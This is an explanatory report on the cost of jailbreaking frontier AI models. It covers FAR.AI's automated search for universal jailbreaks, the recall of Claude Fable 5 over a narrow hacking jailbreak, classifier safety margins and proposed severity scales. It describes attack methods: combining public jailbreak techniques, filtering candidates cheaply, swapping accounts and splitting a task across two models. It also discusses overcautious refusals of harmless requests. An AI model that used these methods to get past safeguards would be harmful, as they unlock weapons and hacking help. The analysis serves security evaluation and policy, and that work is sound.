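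The 30 hours also exclude the time spent by testers who failed. All the testers together spent 1,736 hours to produce that one jailbreak. An attacker couldn't know in advance whether they would be the one to succeed, so they would have to plan for something between those two figures.

The reply is weaker against attackers who have plenty of money or who share their jailbreaks. AISI's results suggest that a few skilled people with good tools can break the safeguards in hours or days, and a government or a rich criminal group could easily pay for that work. Such a group might also use the jailbreak sparingly enough to avoid detection for a long time. If the finder sells it instead, even a long search amounts to little work per customer. For example, 1,736 hours divided among 500 users is about three and a half hours each. A developer that has made universal jailbreaks very time-consuming to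 find therefore still has to patch each one before many people can use it.

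## What it costs to find a universal jailbreak: FAR.AI's test of four models

AISI and Anthropic measured the difficulty of finding universal jailbreaks in hours of work, which vary a lot with who does it. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran the same automated search against four companies' models and calculated the cost in dollars. It found universal jailbreaks for two of the models at less than $300 each and found none for the other two.

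### How the test worked

FAR.AI started with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them from research papers, code repositories and online communities. It usually adapted public techniques instead of copying them, because it expected companies to have patched the exact public prompts. It then randomly generated 1,000 combinations of these blocks, and an experienced red-teamer on its staff chose another 500.

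The test used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Half were technical questions with no stated purpose, and the other half were openly malicious.

Running every combination on every request would have been very expensive, so FAR.AI eliminated combinations in stages. It tried each combination on eight requests per domain and kept it for that domain only if it succeeded on at least four. It repeated this with 24 new requests, then ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in the domain. A combination that succeeded on at least three quarters of them counted as a universal jailbreak for that domain.

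An answer counted as a success only if it complied, addressed the request and contained at least half of the harmful points on a grading key. FAR.AI's staff checked the automatic grader against 600 responses they had labelled by hand. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes, so the totals below are probably too low.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost per find, random search |
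|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference on the weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert's combinations were also more likely to work in several domains.

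Biology was the exception, because neither search found a universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models. This may be partly because the grader missed a third of the real successes in biology, so even a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67%, below the threshold. But the test could detect universal biology jailbreaks, since expert guidance had helped find ten of them on the previous version, Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5's improvement in biology is therefore probably real. In the other four domains, it did the same as or worse than Grok 4.3.

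FAR.AI also sent the harmful requests without any jailbreak and recorded how often each company's system blocked them before the model answered. Google's system blocked at least 97% of the biology requests but almost none in the other domains. xAI's blocked more than 80% in biology, 39% in chemistry and very few elsewhere. Both companies evidently could build a filter but had not extended it to the other domains. Anthropic's classifiers blocked every request in every domain.

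Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, gives a fairly mundane explanation in the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* Every developer began with biology, and a good safeguard takes about a year to refine. He also thinks the line between harmful and harmless questions is clearer in biology than in chemistry, where much of the sensitive knowledge is about ordinary manufacturing. He doesn't think this fully excuses the developers, since the jailbroken models also answered requests in which the user openly stated an intention to hurt people.

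### Turning finds into a price

The $58 and $278 figures are what FAR.AI spent on each model during the random search, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found on that model. They imply that the whole search cost about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

An average of this kind can mislead if many of the finds are nearly the same, or if some passed the threshold by luck. In an appendix to *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI therefore makes a second estimate for an attacker who wants one reliable jailbreak and stops after finding it:

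cost per find = price per request × requests per combination × combinations tried per find × allowance for near-duplicates

This attacker tries each combination on eight requests, and tests it on about a hundred only if it works on at least four. The larger test is usually enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works on 85% of requests from one that works on 75%.

For example, suppose that a request costs five cents, a fifth of the combinations pass the quick test, and one in 50 is universal. The attacker sends an average of 27 requests per combination (eight for every combination, plus 95 more for the fifth that pass), which costs $1.35. Testing 50 combinations therefore costs $67.50. If the successful combinations overlap enough to justify multiplying by 1.5, the estimate rises to about $101. These numbers are invented, but the results for Grok are of the same order of magnitude.

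| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |

An attacker who skipped the quick test would pay five to eleven times as much, up to $6,200 for hacking with Gemini. When FAR.AI varied its other assumptions, the dollar figures changed, but Grok was always the cheapest to break and Gemini the second cheapest.

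When a search finds nothing, there is no average to calculate, so FAR.AI sets a lower bound. The reasoning is the same as for the 1,736 hours of testing on Anthropic's final classifiers, with combinations in place of hours. After 1,000 failures, one can be 95% confident that fewer than three combinations in a thousand work, and that an attacker would have to try at least 333 on average:

lower bound ≈ cost of testing every combination ÷ 3

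The bound depends on the tester's effort as well as the model's strength. A tester who tried ten times as many combinations without success could report a bound ten times as high for the same model. FAR.AI also gives the same $14,200 wherever it found no universal jailbreak, including biology on Grok, although its formula uses each model's own prices. The figure therefore can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

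It is also a bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker would pay less. If the true average were exactly $14,200, someone with $1,000 to spend would have about a 7% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues' novice has just under $30,000, enough for two searches at that average cost.

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates some of these results. Its gap of more than a hundredfold, from $58 to over $14,000, compares a simple average with a bound from the more careful method. When both figures come from the careful method, the gap in hacking is still very large, at least 69-fold for Grok and 24-fold for Gemini. The post also claims that $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every domain. The technical report contradicts this, because no universal jailbreak worked on Grok in biology and most of the random finds worked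 in only one domain.

### What a search cost leaves out

FAR.AI's figures cover the models' usage fees for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and exclude the labour of building it. FAR.AI warns that they are not market prices. They are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

We can still put these figures into the cost model for jailbreak shops. In the earlier example, four patches a month ruined a shop with 20 customers because each new jailbreak cost $1,000. At $58 per jailbreak, the four replacements would cost $11.60 per customer, and the shop would survive. At $14,200 per jailbreak, even a shop with 200 customers would spend $71 per customer to replace one jailbreak a month, more than the $60 subscription. Both calculations assume that all the customers want help in the domain the jailbreak covers.

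Account bans would also raise these costs. A random search on Grok tries about 16 combinations for each universal jailbreak it finds, and each combination starts with eight requests in each of five domains, so the attacker sends over 600 harmful requests. If the company closed an account after every 100 suspicious requests, as assumed earlier, the attacker would go through at least six accounts. Gleave considers bans weak at present because resellers easily supply new accounts, and he suggests that companies require a deposit, perhaps $500, before a customer can use the latest model. If the attacker lost most of each deposit, a search that costs $58 in usage fees would cost around $3,000. Deposits would preserve customers' privacy but shut out some honest customers who can't spare $500.

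### Patching hundreds of jailbreaks

Blocking these jailbreaks one at a time would achieve almost nothing. Suppose xAI blocked 100 of the expert's 385 working combinations. Of the 400 combinations left, 285 would still work, so an attacker picking from them would need 1.4 tries on average instead of 1.3. There are also over 100 million valid combinations in total. If the random sample is representative, more than six million of them would be universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5.

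But there are far fewer weaknesses than working combinations. The same building blocks recur, and the expert mostly did better where the random search had already done well. Across the ten pairs of model and domain for Grok and Gemini, the two methods' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert seems to have exploited known weak points more effectively without discovering new kinds.

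This makes the problem easier to fix than one might expect from the number 385. A company could run a similar search on its own model and train a classifier on hundreds of successful examples, much as Peng and colleagues trained a filter on variants of one jailbreak. FAR.AI likewise recommends turning each jailbreak testers find into a reusable test. If the classifier learned what the examples have in common, it could block many untried combinations, which would make the patch close to a broad defence.

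### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards along with the results. In it, FAR.AI asks developers to protect their models well enough that no known or easily found jailbreak of the types tested can reliably produce usable help with weapons of mass harm or cyberattacks. Developers can choose how to meet the standard, but FAR.AI recommends several layers of safeguards, including classifiers that read the conversation and monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal activity.

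The standard is deliberately low, so a model can pass it and still be insecure. Failing it shows that the developer has not caught up with defences that its competitors have described publicly and already use. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI services, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

This seems a sensible use of a cheap test. A government could make passing it a condition of purchase without deciding what counts as secure enough. The obvious risk is that companies will train their models against the published types of jailbreak and pass without making them much harder to break in other ways. FAR.AI plans to revise the test as techniques change, which should help if it does so often enough. Gray Swan deals with the same problem by keeping its test items private.

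The Minimal Standard also sets the same bar for every model, however capable. A model that can only repeat textbook chemistry and one that can guide a novice through a whole weapons project could both pass FAR.AI's test, although the second needs much stronger safeguards. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, points out that there is no agreement on how to judge whether safeguards are effective or how much stronger they should become as models improve.

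The test also doesn't count false positives, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that Fable 5 had treated his question about how sake is fermented as a biology risk and handed it to a weaker model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index, published in December, that corrects for this. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals. Ideally, a buyer would look at both rankings.

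### Whether attackers move to the weakest model

FAR.AI argues that attackers refused by one model will try others, so the security of the whole market depends on the capable models with the weakest safeguards. Some evidence suggests that attackers do this. Boko Haram's members reportedly used several companies' chatbots, and forum users discussed which models had the weakest safeguards.

The argument can be written as a formula:

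attacker's cost = lowest search cost among the models that can do the task

If Claude and Grok can both do a task, spending more on Claude's safeguards doesn't raise the attacker's cost, while strengthening Grok's might raise it a lot. This makes it important to know how similar the models' abilities are. In August 2026, F5 Labs, the research arm of a security company, gave Grok 4.5 the lowest security score on its leaderboard, 45 against Fable 5's 98. But their capability scores were close, at 54% for Grok and 60% for Fable 5, so an attacker who switched from Claude to Grok would give up rather little capability on average.

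Hacking abilities also look widely shared. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, a benchmark updated in November, gives AI agents 100 websites and online services to break into. Claude Opus 5 broke into 22, and Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each broke into 21. The benchmark did not include Claude Fable 5, which may well be better than all three.

The formula gives a different answer when only one model can do the task, because only that model's safeguards matter. A cheap jailbreak for a weaker model doesn't help. The US government evidently believed that some abilities were confined to the best models. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over their hacking abilities, then asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed what the model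 could do. Average scores can hide such differences, because a model that is six points better overall may be the only one that can complete a particular attack.

Attackers can sometimes get around this by using two models, as Trajectory Labs' testers did with Fable 5.1. If the difficult part of a project looks harmless, an attacker can give it to the strongest model and send the rest to whichever model is easiest to jailbreak.

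Open-weight models appear to be even easier to break than Grok and Gemini. FAR.AI left them out of the first leaderboard while it worked out a fair standard for them, but Gleave says his team has never needed more than a few hours to break one. Davies estimates they are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, was broken in a 15-minute attack. Even if xAI and Google fixed everything FAR.AI found, an attacker could still use an open-weight model for any task it does as well as Grok or Gemini.

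So better safeguards on Grok and Gemini would mainly keep attackers from abilities that open-weight models lack. Open-weight models may not lack much in hacking, judging by DeepSeek's tie with Grok on BB Arena. The safeguards would probably do more to stop casual attackers, who already have an account with one of these companies and might not bother to set up another model. Gleave expects that if all American developers adopted the best safeguards, misuse would move to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. He still thinks strengthening the least robust models is the easiest improvement available.

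Publishing a ranking might also direct attackers to the weakest models. FAR.AI reduced this risk by removing details of the successful jailbreaks and showing the companies the full report before release. Forum users had already worked out that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, so attackers probably learn little from the names alone.

### How far to trust "none found"

FAR.AI used only fixed prompts. It excluded attacks that adapt to a model's refusals, which work best against strong safeguards, because running them at this scale would have been too expensive. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but AISI had found one within six hours in April. If AISI's experts cost $200 an hour (an invented rate), six hours would have cost about $1,200 per expert, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's $14,200. The two organisations define "universal" differently, but the comparison shows that a lower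 bound on the cost of one method is a poor guide to the cost of another.

Gleave says it takes his team on the order of weeks to find a universal jailbreak for the strongest models. He compares such a jailbreak to an undisclosed software flaw, which an attacker has to use sparingly to avoid a patch. He doubted for a decade that anyone could make models robust, but he now thinks defenders have the advantage in stopping models from giving detailed, extended help with harmful requests.

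Another limit is that a model can evidently help someone plan an attack without a universal jailbreak. In November, the US Government Accountability Office obtained attack plans from four chatbots. Gliha and Freeman (2026) report in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* that these included plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive. The chatbots had initially refused, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). These results don't contradict FAR.AI's, because a few harmful answers don't amount to a universal jailbreak.

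FAR.AI also tests models for developers before release, so it has a commercial interest in good relations with some of the companies it might rank. A company that had already fixed the problems FAR.AI found in private testing would also have an advantage in a public test based on similar techniques. Neither is likely to explain the ranking, because F5 Labs also ranked Fable 5 highest for security and Grok 4.5 lowest. F5 Labs found that Grok's security score had fallen from 70 to 45 since version 4.3, which broadly fits FAR.AI's comparison of the two versions.

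Rohin Shah, who leads AI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security", because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. His caution is reasonable, since FAR.AI checked that answers were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. Still, two outside experts reviewed each of the technical requests, and hundreds of successful jailbreaks are hard to dismiss even if some of the answers were wrong. Anthropic's spokesperson attributed the company's result to sustained investment in safeguards.

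Companies also disagree about which problems are severe. Gleave says that one developer told FAR.AI that addressing a serious universal jailbreak was not on its roadmap, while another treated the same kind of output as a top priority. The severity rating that the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November might reduce this disagreement if companies adopt it.

All four companies have since released newer models, so the July prices are out of date. In Gray Swan's November tests, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeded 6.2% of the time on Gemini 4 Neon and 2.9% on GPT-6.2 Astra. Google still seems to be behind OpenAI, though these success rates can't be converted into the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. In Gray Swan's public contest that month, the rate ranged from 0.3% for the hardest of 24 models to break to 11.4% for the easiest, so safeguards remain very uneven.

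FAR.AI also didn't estimate the price of a narrow jailbreak, which is the price that matters most for choosing between patches and broad defences. Its test discarded any combination that worked on only a few requests in a domain. Gleave thinks universal jailbreaks may get too much attention, because a single well-chosen answer can be very valuable. But he expects that having to find a new jailbreak for every question would deter many attackers.

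An attacker who wants only narrow help may not need a jailbreak. FAR.AI sent each request ten times without one and counted it as answered if any of the ten replies was harmful. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 technical requests, including seven about radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

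## The recall of Claude Fable 5 over a narrow jailbreak

Claude Fable 5 was one of the two models on which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in July 2026. In June, it had been offline for almost three weeks because of a narrow jailbreak. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government used export controls to halt access to an AI model already in public use.

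Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive work. Everyone else got Fable 5, so only its safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. Testers had attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

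Researchers at Amazon, which offers Claude to its cloud customers, then found a way past the safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday 11 June. It is unclear whether Amazon had run the tests at the White House's request.

At 5:21 pm the next day, Anthropic received a government order barring every foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

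The order was an odd way to deal with a jailbreak, because it restricted users by nationality rather than by what they did. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American with the jailbreak could have kept using it, while a foreign hospital with no interest in hacking would still have lost the model.

### Two accounts of the dispute

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration reluctantly issued the order. Senior officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them before the order. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision.

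A person familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and that nobody had previously told it of a national security threat. Anthropic said the government's letter did not explain the concern in any detail.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem. Amodei reportedly argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow, so he knew about it before the order arrived, but he may not have known that officials were considering export controls. Neither side disputes that the model was still online when the order arrived.

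The government may also have had evidence that it did not publish. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish why they thought so. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. If the suspicion was correct, the case for acting within a day was much stronger, because a hostile group already had the technique.

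Some critics suspected another motive, because earlier in the year the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

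The demand was not unreasonable, since a company whose safeguards are the only barrier to dangerous abilities should be ready to respond quickly to a credible report. But Anthropic probably had quick options other than a total shutdown. Fable 5 already passed suspicious hacking requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic could perhaps have sent Opus 4.8 every request that looked related to security while it worked on a fix, which would have annoyed programmers but left most other users unaffected.

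Talks continued for two weeks, and Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington. On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a letter from that day in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick noted "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

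### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak had not unlocked any ability that other models lacked. It reported that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. On 12 June, it had described the vulnerabilities as minor, simple and already known, and said other models could find them without a jailbreak.

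This is good evidence that those answers did little harm, but weaker evidence that the technique is safe, because a few answers show only the minimum it can unlock. Someone who used it on harder software might have found flaws that no weaker model could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to the new model, but it does not describe a search for stronger variants or explain how much guidance it gave the weaker models. The guidance matters because finding a flaw is much easier for a model that has been told where to look.

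The demonstration code is also harder to dismiss than the list of vulnerabilities. Anthropic later published the four categories of hacking request that its classifiers distinguish. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of power supplies. They should also block "high-risk dual use", which is work that security professionals need to do but that imitates an attack, such as developing exploits or finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss. They should allow many low-risk requests, such as finding flaws that other tools can find, and all benign ones, such as debugging.

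Code that shows how to exploit a flaw seems to belong in the high-risk category, yet Anthropic called the whole episode a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work. That may be fair if the demonstration was trivial, but then the judgement depends on how little the code added to what other models offer, rather than on its category.

Outsiders had little basis for choosing between the two sides. CNAS, writing while Fable 5 was still offline, described the severity as contested. It also mentioned reports that several companies besides Amazon had jailbroken the model, whereas Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks within days. That is true of the safeguards as users experienced them, but it doesn't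 distinguish a jailbreak that allows attacks from one that allows ordinary bug-hunting.

### The safety margin

Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak was minor depends on its safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block on purpose. Classifiers make mistakes near the boundary between harmless and harmful requests. Anthropic sets its classifiers to start blocking well before that boundary, so a mistake is less likely to let a dangerous request through.

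Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives every request a danger score between 0 and 1 and blocks any request that scores above a threshold. A jailbreak lowers every score by 0.2. The last two columns compare the results at a threshold of 0.6, which leaves hardly any margin, and at 0.3, which leaves a wide one.

| Request | Normal score | Score with jailbreak | Threshold of 0.6 | Threshold of 0.3 |
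|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debug a web page | 0.2 | 0.0 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Find a simple flaw in a program | 0.4 | 0.2 | Allowed | Blocked, unless jailbroken |
| Build a working attack | 0.7 | 0.5 | Blocked, unless jailbroken | Blocked |

With the wide margin, the jailbreak still gets past the classifier, but only for the request that was probably harmless. Anthropic places every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June in this minor group. A stronger technique that lowered scores by 0.5 would defeat both thresholds, so a margin helps mainly against weak jailbreaks.

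The margin can also give developers early warning. If a technique moves scores by 0.2, the classifier has a weakness that somebody else may learn to exploit better. Developers therefore have reason to patch even minor jailbreaks, though they may not need to do so within 90 minutes.

The margin inconveniences the users in the middle row. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate people. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged the model's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes asking Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks and ending up in a conversation with Opus 4.8 instead.

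The company chooses the size of the margin and can revise it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes a later update that made the biology classifier block far fewer harmless requests than at launch. Releasing a powerful model with a wide margin seems sensible, as long as the company narrows it as the classifiers improve.

### What the new classifier achieved

Anthropic trained the new classifier to block Amazon's technique, which it does in over 99% of cases. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber also credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, but Anthropic's statement doesn't include that claim. If CAISI did think the original safeguards were so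 strong, its view is hard to reconcile with its own department's decision to restrict the model.

The patch probably didn't prevent much harm. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had named among the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. A person who tries Amazon's technique today might therefore get much the same help from the fallback model. The patch would be more useful if the technique could have led to things that Opus 4.8 can't do, which officials seem to have feared and Anthropic seems to have denied. In that case, the jailbreak was also more serious than Anthropic admitted.

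The patch's drawbacks are easier to see. Anthropic has not published the real increase in false positives, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose programmers send Fable 5 ten million harmless requests a day, the new classifier wrongly flags an extra 0.1% of them, and 100 people a day try the reported technique. The patch would stop at least 99 of those attempts and send 10,000 harmless requests to a weaker model. When few people know a technique, almost any measurable increase in false positives will affect far more honest users than attackers.

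*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after the model came back, some users complained that coding was more restricted and basic biology questions were censored, while others objected to new usage limits. (Its publisher, DeepLearning.AI, discloses that its founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.) These complaints are poor evidence about the patch itself, because a classifier for one hacking technique should not affect biology questions, and the biology filters had been strict since launch. However, Anthropic confirmed that some routine coding tasks would go to Opus 4.8, and promised to get better at distinguishing misuse from legitimate requests over the following weeks.

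Besides the classifier, the settlement included other changes. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks. It also set up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and opened a new reporting programme for outsiders. These changes could shorten the lifetime of many future jailbreaks, so they may matter more than the classifier.

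### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and the government had no shared way of describing how bad a jailbreak was. At the start of July, Anthropic published an early draft of a shared scale it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. A jailbreak's level depends on four criteria.

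| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | An attack works on the first or second try |
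| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Ease of weaponization is easy to confuse with capability gain and discoverability. Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using AI models. A jailbreak that needs a lot of clever prompting but produces work that impresses security experts would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Ease of weaponization also assumes that the attacker already has the technique, while discoverability covers how they might get it.

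The scale adds the four scores together. Addition may look crude, but it is reasonable if each score is roughly logarithmic, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities behind them:

log(gain × breadth × ease × spread) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(spread)

If each point tripled a jailbreak's seriousness, for instance, a jailbreak that gained two points for discoverability after a leak would become nine times as serious. Multiplication also fits the cost model, in which the cost per person falls to a tenth when a jailbreak reaches ten times as many people.

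The addition has two exceptions. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, whatever its other scores. Reviewers may never lower the calculated level, but they may raise it if they think the criteria understate the danger. Anthropic's examples are a jailbreak that nobody can fix soon, one that becomes worse in combination with others, and one that produces a single very dangerous answer.

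Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021 and let attackers take control of a huge number of servers. If a jailbroken model had discovered the flaw just before then, when no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been severe. Because the flaw was new, critical and in very common software, reviewers could have raised the rating to the top level even if the technique did nothing else. A jailbreak that produced the same answer today would rate zero, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

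On this logic, the Amazon jailbreak scores zero if Anthropic was right about the weaker models. Its narrowness, which both sides argued about for much of June, would then be irrelevant. If Anthropic was wrong, the jailbreak would score above zero for capability gain but still low for breadth. It would also score low for discoverability, unless the Chinese-linked group really had it.

### How the scale treats reuse and spread

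How reusable a jailbreak is depends largely on how broad it is and how easy it is to find. Anthropic notes that a broad technique is also more likely to work for every step of a harmful project.

Discoverability can change quickly, so a rating needs a date. The "Anarchy" prompts that Discord users tried to keep to themselves in 2023 would have scored low in April and near the maximum by September, even if nobody had edited them. Confidential reporting keeps the score down, but a low score can be falsely reassuring. After one trusted tester reports a jailbreak, someone else may be using it without reporting it, and the raters would not know.

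The draft has no criterion for transfer. A technique that works on five companies' models gets the same breadth score as one that works only on Claude, if both unlock the same tasks. The omission is understandable in a scale for judging risk to one product, but transfer keeps a technique useful after the first company has patched it. Transfer could even lower a jailbreak's rating, because answers that the technique also gets from a rival's model are arguably available elsewhere, which makes the capability gain smaller.

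The same thing happens when a rival has poor safeguards. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Any hacking help those models can give is within reach of a moderately determined attacker, so a jailbreak that gets only that much from Fable 5 adds little harm. This is a correct account of the additional harm, but using it to decide what to fix lets each company point to the others and rate its own jailbreaks as minor.

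CNAS proposes slightly different criteria: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Three of these resemble Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. Depth is new, and distinguishes a jailbreak that works for a single answer from one that keeps working through a long conversation or lets an AI agent carry out many steps. That seems a useful addition, since a technique that fails after one exchange is of little use for a long attack. CNAS would also distinguish between publishing a general technique, which readers have to do some work to use, and publishing the exact prompt, which they can copy.

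### Objections to scoring jailbreaks

Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, calls the draft a reasonable start but warns that CVSS has been a poor guide to which flaws to fix first. A CVSS score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach it. The newsletter cites research in which fixing flaws in order of CVSS severity did no better than picking them at random. The US government has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines for its agencies with a method that considers such factors.

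The jailbreak scale could have the same problem. It ignores what the jailbroken model is connected to, and the newsletter points out that a jailbroken customer-service chatbot is very different from a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers. The scale also has no separate criterion for evidence of actual use. Such use appears in Anthropic's example of the most severe class, a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks. The company promises to start work on mitigations immediately in that case, but ideally it would start earlier.

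Resilient Cyber also objects that companies have an obvious conflict of interest when they rate jailbreaks of their own products. It would prefer the scoring to be based at an organization such as OWASP, a non-profit that already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author discloses that he is a founding member of that project. AI Frontiers describes the conflict from the side of a tester, FAR.AI, saying that companies listen to its reports but dispute how severe the problems are and set their own timetables for fixing them.

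The rule that reviewers may only raise a rating offers limited protection against this, because a company that scores capability gain as zero never reaches the other criteria, and a minimum level of 0 constrains nobody. In the Fable 5 case, the most important score would have come from Anthropic's own comparison with weaker models. That comparison may well have been accurate, but an outside laboratory should have made it.

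The Frontier Model Forum proposed the industry's next rating system on 10 November. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, describes it as a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which correspond closely to the first three of Anthropic's criteria. A common scale would at least keep every company and regulator from using a different one, which Resilient Cyber considers the worst outcome. But the Forum is an industry body, so the objection about companies judging their own products also applies to its scale. Because the scale resembles CVSS, it is also open to the same criticism about context and actual use.

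### Universality as a test of danger

On 12 June, Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It pointed out that every company's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. That would be true if the standard applied to every model, but an official told Axios that the government was concerned only about models at or above the level of Mythos and did not see the same risk in others on the market. Even this narrower standard would affect more companies with each generation of models. OpenAI had to give the government a preview of GPT-5.6 before its wide release in July.

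The government recalled Fable 5 over a narrow jailbreak, but it did not recall Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro after *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* showed in late July that both had cheap universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, though it tested the model after the recall, with the new classifier in place. The government evidently cared more about what a model could do once jailbroken than about how much of it one technique unlocked. That priority is defensible, since a narrow jailbreak of a model that is exceptional at hacking may be more dangerous than a universal jailbreak of a mediocre one.

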